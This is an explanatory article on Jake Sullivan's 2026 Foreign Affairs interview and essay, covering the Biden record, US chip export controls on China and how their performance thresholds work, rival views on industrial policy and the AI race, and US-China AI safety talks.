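# Jake Sullivan's Foreign Affairs interview on AI, chip controls and competition with China

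## The interview and the record it looks back on

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser throughout Joe Biden's term as US president, from January 2021 to January 2025. In that post, he ran the White House staff that combines the views of the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies into a recommendation for the president. He helped to put advanced computer chips near the centre of American policy towards China. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large numbers of these chips. The Biden administration restricted sales of them to China and paid companies to build chip factories in the United States. Sullivan still argues for this policy, part of which the Trump administration has since loosened.

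Sullivan spoke with Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, on 20 April 2026. The magazine, which the Council on Foreign Relations publishes, released the 58-minute podcast episode, *Is America Losing the High Ground?*, on 23 April in its weekly series *The Foreign Affairs Interview*. The series carried no interview with Sullivan in 2025.

### The episode and its guest

The magazine's description of the episode lists the war in Iran, the war in Ukraine, Gaza, competition with China, and what American power will look like after President Donald Trump's second term as topics. According to the description, AI makes all of these harder and riskier to manage, a point drawn from "The Tech High Ground", Sullivan's essay in the May/June 2026 issue. The description does not mention chips or export controls, and the essay covers Sullivan's views on technology more fully.

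American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran at the end of February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the two-week ceasefire that Trump announced on 7 April had about a day left when the two men spoke. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing a little over three weeks later. Just before that trip, Foreign Affairs said in its introduction to another episode that a hard line on China had long seemed to be the one bipartisan position in American foreign policy, and that Trump had upended it. Sullivan had built much of his China policy while that consensus seemed to hold.

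Kurtz-Phelan worked for Sullivan at the State Department early in Barack Obama's presidency, as the magazine discloses in the description.

Hudson Institute's *Dialogues on American Foreign Policy and World Affairs* (2019) traces Sullivan's early career from Minneapolis through Yale and a Rhodes scholarship to jobs with Senator Amy Klobuchar and then Hillary Clinton. Under Obama he directed policy planning, the State Department's in-house strategy office, and in 2016 he advised Clinton's presidential campaign on foreign policy, according to The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks a lot about what we could've done differently* (2025). Center on Global Energy Policy's *Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer on the US-Iran Deal* calls him the chief architect of Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy, which bears directly on technology. It also credits him with "small yard, high fence", his phrase for strict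 controls on a short list of technologies that matter most to security, with other trade left open.

Sullivan now holds a professorship in statecraft and world order, named after Henry Kissinger, at the Harvard Kennedy School and a fellowship at the University of New Hampshire's Carsey School. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Former National Security Advisors Examine America's Evolving National Security Strategy* lists both posts. Sullivan also co-hosts *The Long Game*, a foreign policy podcast, with Jon Finer, his deputy in the Biden White House. Semafor's *Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer on trading the Situation Room* (2026) reported that the show started in autumn 2025 with Vox as its production partner.

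### How Sullivan judges the Biden years

In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, while still in office, Sullivan argued that the essence of Biden's foreign policy was to lay "a new foundation of American strength". *A Conversation with Jake Sullivan* (Miller and Sullivan, 2025) starts from that passage. Sullivan thinks the administration did well by that measure. In the interview, excerpted in *That Is a Five-Alarm Fire* (Miller, 2025), he cites what Biden left to Trump: Finland and Sweden in NATO, Asian alliances that had expanded to include technology and clean energy, a closer relationship with India, and new ties with Vietnam and Angola. A month earlier, in Persuasion's *Jake Sullivan on National Security* (2025), he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that nine NATO allies spent 2% of GDP on defence when Trump left office in 2021, and 23 did when Biden left.

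The chip policy was part of a broader programme that Sullivan called "foreign policy for the middle class". When Mounk asked what this had meant in practice, Sullivan described mostly industrial measures: rebuilding manufacturing capacity, controlling exports of high-end chips, bringing strategic industries home, and securing supply chains that a rival could not cut. Mounk objected that such a broad slogan can justify any decision. Sullivan largely agreed, saying that the principle was insufficient on its own because any foreign policy choice can be connected to it. He also did not claim that it wins elections. That leaves a ranking of priorities, which is more modest than the name suggests but easier to defend.

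A harder problem for Sullivan's verdict is how quickly a successor could undo the work. In March 2025, less than eight weeks after leaving the White House, he told Miller that the new administration had turned from adding partners to subtracting them, starting with Europe and Canada. If the foundation was as strong as he says, it should have been harder to abandon. The technology policies also differ in how easily a successor can undo them. Congress wrote the subsidies for chip factories into law, but the export controls are executive branch rules that the next president can rewrite without a vote.

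On the wars, Sullivan concedes more about how the administration carried out its decisions than about the decisions themselves, most clearly on Afghanistan. He still thinks Biden was right to end a twenty-year war, and he notes that the predicted collapse of American alliances never came. But he told Miller that in the days before the final withdrawal in 2021, Washington deferred too much to the Afghan government, which feared a panic, and should have signalled earlier that an evacuation was coming.

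Ukraine gets the firmest defence. Intelligence agencies had told the White House that there was a real though not overwhelming risk of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon, and Sullivan argues in the Persuasion interview that nobody in his job could have given that risk a weight of zero. Mounk put the opposite charge, that the United States had sent Ukraine enough to survive and never enough to win. Sullivan answered weapon by weapon:

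- Biden authorised F-16 fighters in May 2023, and by February 2025 Ukraine had about 18 of them and 16 pilots, who flew mostly in defence.
- Ukraine received one battalion of Abrams tanks and never asked for a second.
- It fired hundreds of ATACMS, a long-range missile, in 2024, with no dramatic effect on the battlefield that Sullivan could see.

He conceded that there had been good-faith disagreement inside the administration, and that officials learned over time that they could give more. His answer works well against the idea of a single decisive weapon but is weaker on timing. By 2024 the enemy had had two years to adapt, so the effect of missiles fired then is little guide to what the same missiles would have done in 2022. The shortage of trained pilots in 2025 may also be partly the result of a late start.

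On Gaza, Miller asked whether the administration had done enough on humanitarian aid. Sullivan said it could have done more, though he believes American pressure prevented a massive famine. He also regretted that the administration never found a workable plan for governing Gaza after the war. He would not say that it should have withheld more weapons from Israel, because he found it very difficult to reconcile a cut-off with the attacks on Israel by Hezbollah, the Houthis, militias in Iraq and Syria, and Iran itself. Yet the administration did withhold 2,000-pound bombs because of the damage they do in crowded cities, so it was able to hold back some weapons while supplying others. Critics asked whether it should have withheld other weapons too, but Sullivan mainly argued against a general cut-off, which is easier to reject.

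Sullivan grew more critical of the Trump administration early in 2025, while his tone on the Biden record stayed much the same through the year. In February he told Persuasion that it was too early to tell whether Trump's threats would bring results, and that he was trying to avoid hot takes. In March he was still wary of scorecards on foreign policy, but he called the pressure on American democratic institutions a five-alarm fire. When he visited Dartmouth College in November, the student newspaper took its headline from his remark that he thinks a lot about what the Biden administration could have done differently in Gaza. ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* covered industrial policy, the Taiwan Strait and Russian nuclear threats, and its host expressly left Afghanistan, Gaza and the pace of arming Ukraine to other shows.

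The priority Sullivan gave AI in 2026 dates back to at least February 2025. When Mounk asked him that month what people should worry about more, he named AI as the most world-changing threat and opportunity, and expected its effects to arrive within Trump's term.

### Chips, compute and export licences

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Each step is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, but the largest models need well over 10²⁵ such operations. Ordinary processors are good at working through a few long chains of instructions. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw video games, suit this work far better because they do thousands of small calculations at once. Developers link tens of thousands of GPUs or more in a data centre and run them for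 weeks or months. Using a finished model also takes chips, and a model that works on a task for hours needs many times more of them than one that answers a short question.

People in the field call this processing power compute. A developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Clever engineering can make up for some of the difference, and one of the main disputes over the controls is how much. Compute appeals to governments as a point of control because it depends on chips, which are physical goods that very few companies can make, whereas ideas and software can cross borders in seconds.

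The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market. It has no chip factories and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced ones mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, but it cannot buy EUV machines. Sinica's *The DeepSeek Moment* identifies the latest Nvidia GPUs and EUV equipment as the key goods that Washington has tried to keep from China.

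The United States gets its leverage from this narrow supply chain but also depends on it. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off American companies too. That is why Sullivan, in the Persuasion interview, counted TSMC's new factories in Arizona among the administration's achievements, alongside the export controls.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer abroad. Most American goods don't need one. For items on a control list, the exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, and state the item, its recipient and its intended use. BIS consults other departments, then approves the sale, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. BIS often publishes in advance whether it is inclined to approve or refuse, so a government can tighten or relax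 a control considerably without changing the list. American rules also apply to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so they can cover a chip made in Taiwan that never passes through the United States.

Older export controls covered goods with an identifiable link to arms or weapons of mass destruction, as the export control lawyer Kevin Wolf explains in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Congress later asked for controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies too, but Wolf says neither the first Trump administration nor, at first, the Biden administration clearly defined national security in this wider sense. Sullivan did so in a September 2022 speech, where he argued for controlling technologies such as advanced chips and AI because they multiply a country's strength across many fields, whether or not a given chip goes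 into a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the aim as slowing Chinese innovation, especially where it would help China's military close the gap with the United States.

The main policy steps since then, with the subsidy law that came just before the speech, are these:

- **August 2022:** Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act.
- **October 2022:** BIS issues broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
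- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip controls.
- **December 2024:** BIS extends them to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration withdraws the AI diffusion rule.
- **July 2025:** It agrees to let H20 sales resume.
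- **December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.

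## Sullivan's case on AI and technological power, and its rivals

By April 2026 the Trump administration had withdrawn one of Biden's main chip rules and loosened others. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), the essay behind the interview, Sullivan defends the reasoning for those rules and makes it part of a much larger plan for American industry, the armed forces and diplomacy. According to Foreign Affairs, the interview also covers the wars in Iran and Ukraine, which the essay does not discuss.

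### Production as well as invention

Sullivan calls technology the central front of the rivalry between the United States and China. He thinks Beijing wants other countries to depend on China while China depends on nobody. For decades, he writes, American policy instead assumed that China had the same goals as the United States and was a few steps behind, good at copying and dependent on Western technology. In his account, China can achieve its aim without leading in every advanced field, by controlling some of the inputs that modern economies and armies can't do without. Sullivan says it already controls processed rare earths, pharmaceutical ingredients and batteries, and is pursuing robotics.

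Sullivan's main example is batteries. China produces more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has about three-quarters of the capacity to make battery cells. It captured the supply chain first and then, he argues, moved ahead in battery research too. He thinks it is trying to do the same in biotechnology. China has also used its control of inputs as leverage, cutting off processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes.

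Sullivan concludes that a country that stops making things will eventually invent less. When factories move abroad, the knowledge of how to run them follows, and designers lose the feedback that helps them improve. He cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who describe how tradespeople became the innovative engineers of the Industrial Revolution. The claim needs more support, because Nvidia leads in AI chips without making any itself. Nvidia's reliance on Taiwan is a good reason to have some factories at home or in safer allied countries, but a weaker reason for the broad manufacturing revival Sullivan wants.

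His plan has four goals, the "high ground" of the title. The United States should be able to produce advanced technology at scale, and its military should adopt new technology fast enough to deter a war over Taiwan. American technology and standards should underpin the world's digital systems. Relations with China should be stable enough for the two countries to manage shared dangers. He considers computing, biotechnology and clean energy the most important fields of technology.

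Sullivan would pursue the first goal with industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries through subsidies, loans, purchases or protection. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop and deliver a COVID-19 vaccine. He wants a similar effort for batteries and drones, and for robots and AI in American factories. The government would invest directly, set minimum prices, buy from domestic producers and encourage companies to sign long-term contracts with them. It would also put tariffs on Chinese goods in strategic sectors while leaving most trade alone. Sullivan doesn't expect full self-sufficiency, but he argues that each weakness Washington and its allies remove deprives China of important leverage, even if others remain.

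### What industrial policy costs

Jason Furman had already made the economic case against Biden's version of this policy in *The Post-Neoliberal Delusion* (2025). Furman chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Kurtz-Phelan interviewed him about the essay in February 2025 for the same Foreign Affairs podcast.

Furman's main objection is crowding out. A subsidised chip plant competes with other factories for builders, equipment and skilled workers, which raises the price of all three. Heavy government borrowing pushes up interest rates and the dollar, so unsubsidised companies pay more to borrow and find it harder to sell abroad. Furman's figures fit this account. Factory construction more than doubled in five years, but investment in industrial equipment did not rise. Manufacturing output stayed flat, as it had since 2014, and manufacturing's share of jobs fell as fast as it had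 under Obama and in Trump's first term. Similarly, highway spending rose 36% between mid-2019 and mid-2024, but costs rose faster, and real infrastructure spending fell 17%.

Furman also attacks the idea that such policies cost ordinary Americans nothing. He writes that by keeping and extending tariffs, the administration was "pursuing foreign policy at the expense of the middle class", nearly the reverse of Sullivan's slogan. He thinks limits on trade with China may be worth their cost, but says Biden never told the public about that cost.

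Furman makes an exception for chips. He thinks subsidizing domestic chip production is worthwhile even if it crowds out other industries, because market prices don't reflect the security it brings. He judged that the CHIPS Act was succeeding in moving advanced production to the United States, though it had not made chips cheaper or increased employment overall.

The essay drew quick replies from the left. Kuttner (2025) blamed the older free-market policies, and Furman's part in them, for destroying factory jobs and preparing the way for Trump. Hughes, in *Wait a second, Jason*, defended the turn away from those policies as valuable and transformative. Neither point resolves the problem of crowding out, because the new approach may cost too much even if the old one failed.

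Parts of Sullivan's own essay work as a reply to Furman, though it does not mention him. Sullivan wants faster permits because approval can delay new construction by a decade, and Furman also blames slow permitting for much of the infrastructure failure. Sullivan also says that each administration should publish criteria for deciding which industries are strategic. He borrows four from the scholar Chris Miller: a clear link to national security, a tendency towards monopoly, difficulty of rebuilding the industry in a crisis, and large benefits for the industries around it.

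These criteria would help only if they excluded some industries. Sullivan defends the Biden administration's choice of the car industry by arguing that its factories can switch products in an emergency and that it buys from many other industries. The same argument could apply to several other large industries. His list also includes electric vehicles, drones, robotics and biotechnology, and he gives no total cost for supporting them all. Furman's exception for chips could extend to some of these, but each addition makes labour and capital more expensive for other industries. Much of the crowding out under Biden came from the wider spending programme, including the $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law, so a narrow industrial policy with a tighter budget would do less damage than Furman's figures suggest.

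### Eight futures for AI

How much the United States should spend on AI in particular depends on how the technology develops. Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, offered a way to plan without knowing. Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the US government. They start from three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for a long time with uneven abilities?
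- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced models, or concentrating on using and selling what others have invented?

Two possible answers to each question produce eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
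| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lone lead and win trust |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI-enabled threats |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and spread AI early |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into shared benefits |
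| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G |

In World One, even a narrow lead could bring lasting military and economic power. Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might need a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military-style secrecy and wider emergency powers over industry. Officials would have to choose between a single national developer, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which may move faster. They would tighten export controls as far as they could enforce them and protect the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They would also need to talk to Beijing about the risk of losing control of the technology. An agreement to slow down would be plausible, but each side would have much to gain from breaking it.

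In World Seven, China is also racing, but AI has limits and is easy to copy, so secrecy brings little benefit. Investors hold back because rivals can quickly copy whatever they pay for, and influence goes to the country whose systems spread first. Washington might do better to publish safe versions of its models or license them widely than to guard them like weapons, as it would in World One. It might also do better to finance data centres and networks abroad through the Development Finance Corporation, its overseas investment agency. Export controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases could hurt the American effort.

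Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. They don't say which world they would choose. On PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said that the heads of major American laboratories believe they are in World One. But he also said that Chinese companies quickly follow American releases through distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), and he called easy catch-up "totally credible", which points to a different world.

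He is far less tentative about chips. In his later essay he describes relaxing controls on advanced computing as giving up one of America's most decisive advantages. The two positions are compatible if copying a model is easy but getting the hardware to train and run many of them is hard. He and Feldman draw this distinction themselves. The case for controls then depends on hardware remaining scarce in all eight worlds.

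### Kahl's doubt about a single winner

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, doubts that either the United States or China can win the AI competition overall. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides it into the best models, control of chips and data centres, influence over the technology that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the rest. By his figures, American firms controlled about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. Yet for routine tasks such as summarising documents or answering customers, the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones.

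Kahl expects an "asymmetric" division, with American companies ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies ahead in cheaper systems and physical machines. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to integrate AI into the economy and another to integrate it into national security organisations.

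Sullivan agrees with much of this, including that the contest has no finish line and that being first to invent something is not enough. He and Kahl differ over what Washington can achieve. Sullivan wants it to lead in invention, production, supply and adoption at the same time, while Kahl expects that it will have to accept Chinese leads in some of them. Kahl's forecast is more realistic about money and political attention, and the battery figures in Sullivan's own essay support it.

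Superintelligence would pose the strongest challenge to this forecast. A system that could improve itself and design better robots, weapons and factories might extend a country's lead in models to every other field. Kahl's separate races would then start to merge, as in World One. But someone would still have to build the machines the system designed, and China has more factories.

### Private firms, exports and safety

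The Trump administration relies more heavily on private companies. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies soon after taking office. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that there is a race with China worth running.

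David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser at the time, made a similar argument for exports. In May 2025 he complained that the AI diffusion rule, Biden's rule on how many advanced chips each country could buy, held back American technology around the world, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). When a country builds on American chips and software, Chinese companies don't win that market. Kahl describes similar reasoning behind the H200 sales to China, which were meant to earn money for American firms and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead. In June 2026, after Sacks had left the White House, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation.

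Sullivan agrees with much of this. He also wants the world to run on American AI, and he calls the companies building it a massive national asset. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a Cognitive Revolution episode recorded about a week after the Action Plan came out, he said much of the plan reflected a bipartisan consensus. His main complaint was that the administration promised to deny China advanced compute while letting it buy H20 chips. In his 2026 essay, he also praises Trump's investments in rare earths and magnets, which are a form of industrial policy.

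Sullivan disagrees with the administration about what companies will do if the government leaves them alone. He and Feldman write that some would rather build their largest data centres overseas, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. Investors prefer software to factories because it grows faster and earns more. Too much power could also end up with a few people who answer mainly to shareholders.

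Sullivan denies that safety rules necessarily slow innovation. His example on PBS was the early railways, where trains ran slowly until government and industry agreed on track widths, switches and signals. Track widths are a favorable example for him, because a common width helps every operator at once. But a safety test before an AI system's release takes time and money from the company that runs it, and mostly benefits the public. He also argues that uncertainty makes businesses and officials reluctant to adopt AI, so trustworthy systems will spread faster. This argument is more convincing, though it works best for hospitals, banks and government agencies, where failures have serious consequences. He admits that ethical limits on military AI will make competition harder, because rivals are unlikely to observe them, but he still considers the limits essential.

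Sullivan's language on safety has grown stronger since he left office. In the 2025 podcast he found the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and preferred to work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs. He took the extreme scenarios seriously and had passed *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of runaway AI progress, to many colleagues, but he was wary of settling on rules while experts disagreed so widely. His 2026 essay asks for standard tests of AI systems before release, common screening in synthetic biology, and reports when experiments or systems fail. By October 2026 he was telling a Harvard audience that the most important race might be to avoid a race to the bottom, in which neither country takes safety measures because each is intent on beating the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026)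 reported that he also called Americans' distrust of AI logical, given the warnings from the people building it.

### Talks with Beijing

Sullivan wants the United States to compete and negotiate with China at the same time, because neither country can easily stop a race to the bottom alone. He calls this managed competition. He said in the 2025 podcast that rivalry with China is a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain will end, and that changing China's government should not be an American aim. He expects AI talks to become as serious and technical as Cold War arms control, and harder. Measuring what an AI system can do, or checking whether a country is keeping a promise about it, is not as simple as counting missiles.

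The Biden administration made a modest start on addressing AI risk with China. Sullivan and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, prepared a proposal for their presidents to order talks on the subject, and officials from the two countries held the first session in Geneva in 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI systems, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told PBS that this was the first US-China agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. He also called it relatively low-hanging fruit, though it took nearly a year to negotiate.

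The agreement gives neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. It also covers only the decision itself, so software that warns of an attack or recommends a response could still influence the people who decide. Its main value is as a precedent, because Beijing accepted a specific limit on military AI while it was protesting American chip controls.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised a harder objection when he asked how either country could trust the other's promises if each hopes to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Sullivan replied that some ambiguity about ultimate aims is safer than declaring them too early. In his essay, he adds that a stronger United States will have more leverage to secure agreements on risk. That leverage may help persuade Beijing to negotiate, but a country that believes it is behind also has a reason to refuse limits until it has caught up.

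In February 2026 Sullivan urged Trump and Xi to restart the talks that year, and they did. At their Beijing summit in May they agreed to a new round on AI safety. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. When Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"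 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An incident channel can help once something has gone wrong, but it does not limit what either country builds. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the summit left the dispute over technology competition unresolved. Sullivan told the Harvard audience in October that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", or controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops, but he expected that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate.

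## Do chip controls on China work?

Unlike an agreement on the pace of AI, chip controls don't need China's consent. Sullivan explained the reasoning for them in a September 2022 speech, three weeks before the first major rule. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* described four policy pillars in the speech, and the one on protecting American technology had the largest consequences. American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in sensitive fields. Sullivan said that for technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, the United States now had to keep "as large a lead as possible".

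A month later Sullivan was talking about a "small yard, high fence", which sounds more modest. Bob Davis pointed this out when he interviewed Sullivan for The Wire China in early 2026. Sullivan replied that China could still buy chips for games, consumer electronics and most other commercial purposes. Inside the yard, he did not want to sell China chips that were only one generation behind the best. He said that even before ChatGPT came out, the administration was convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that computing power would be central to leading in it.

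The two phrases are compatible, since one is about how many goods to control and the other is about how strictly to control them. But Sullivan chose these chips because so much else depends on them, so controlling them can have a very wide effect even though the list is short.

### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. BIS said it acted because China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power. BIS would deny most of these licences by default.

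BIS now calls that measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and AI chips usually work with short numbers of 16 or 8 bits because these make calculations faster and are still precise enough. BIS calculates that a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or with 600 trillion at 8 bits. Exporters must use the highest score the chip can achieve, so a maker can't bring a chip under the limit by quoting its speed at a precision that gives a lower score.

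Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly over the limit, and its link speed is exactly 600. BIS seems to have set the thresholds to cover the A100. The chip's successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of roughly 15,800. Both chips needed a licence.

Nvidia responded with new versions of its chips for the Chinese market. The H800 had the same computing power for AI as the H100, but Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. A chip needed a licence only if it met the conditions for both computing power and link speed, so the H800 was legal to export without one. A slow link slows training, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, but good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips spend less time waiting.

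A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence, and the H800 now needed one. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small, powerful chips that each stayed under 4,800 but together did the work of a large one.

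| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. It is a large chip with much of its processor switched off, which keeps both TPP and density low. But it kept a lot of fast memory, which TPP does not measure. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, so the H20 was considerably better at running models than its TPP suggests. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to China. That made it harder for Huawei to build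 a rival to the H20, but the H20 itself stayed legal until April 2025.

### Sullivan's defence and the H200

In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, published in January 2026, Sullivan defended the controls by arguing that chips were China's main constraint in AI, since it had enough electricity, money and talent. He therefore called Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 "a gift to China". The American government was to take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and about the same total processing performance, which is almost seven times that of the H20.

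Nvidia's newest family of chips, Blackwell, remained off limits. The December 2025 decision came close to selling China the generation just behind the best, a practice Sullivan had rejected in 2022. He told The Wire China that his own policy would not have allowed it.

He also told The Verge that H200s would let Tencent and Alibaba use American hardware to sell Chinese models to the rest of the world. Chinese companies had struggled to build data centres abroad because they could not make enough chips. His point is a good answer to the claim that chip exports spread American technology, because customers would be using a Chinese model and might never notice whose chip it ran on.

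On the morning of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas publicised an operation that had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. By that afternoon, Trump had said that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved Chinese customers.

Sullivan had not expected this. In 2022 he ran a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room on an AI arms race with China, and every scenario assumed that the export controls would continue. He told The Verge that this assumption was perhaps "a failure of imagination". A president can quickly lift the controls, which is a real weakness in the policy because a chip shortage does its damage over many years.

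### Three objections

Nvidia argues that the controls give up a large market and push China to build its own chips faster. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Some American companies had feared this from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a letter in which a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone.

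Sullivan answers the commercial point by citing Nvidia's market value, which rose from less than $400 billion when it objected to the controls in 2022 to several trillion three years later. Nvidia could therefore prosper without unrestricted access to China, though its market value doesn't show how much more it would have earned with that access. He also warns that China will push Nvidia out once it has learned enough, as he thinks it is doing to Tesla.

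In response to the objection that chip controls encourage Chinese substitutes, Sullivan writes in his *Foreign Affairs* essay that Beijing had already made its own chip industry a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone contemplated the controls. This is true but answers only half of the objection, because chip designers need demanding customers as well as government-funded factories. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia. The controls raised demand for Chinese chips by sending some of those customers to Huawei, but they also held down supply by withholding equipment that Huawei's manufacturer needs. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well the equipment controls work.

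Beijing calls the policy containment, and in March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Sullivan denies wanting to separate the two economies or deprive China of commercial technology. Xi's charge is wrong about trade in general, since most of it continued, but it is much closer to the truth about AI. A Chinese retailer needs the same licence as a military laboratory because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell who will use a product for what. The American aim of keeping the largest possible lead in a technology that will transform nearly everything is also bound to look like containment to China.

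How Beijing sees the controls affects how it retaliates. Sullivan told The Wire China that the small yard was partly meant to show that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and Sullivan called that response manageable. He contrasts it with 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs of 145% and China retaliated heavily by restricting rare earth exports. But export controls can provoke heavy retaliation too. China announced its broadest rare earth controls in October 2025, ten days after BIS had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

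The third objection is that the controls kept expanding. The 2022 chip rule applied to China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to every country under an American arms embargo, to Macau, and to many other countries through which chips might reach the embargoed ones. It also covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in the embargoed countries. BIS added memory chips in 2024. Sullivan lists advanced biotechnology equipment and American investment in Chinese quantum computing as further uses of the same approach.

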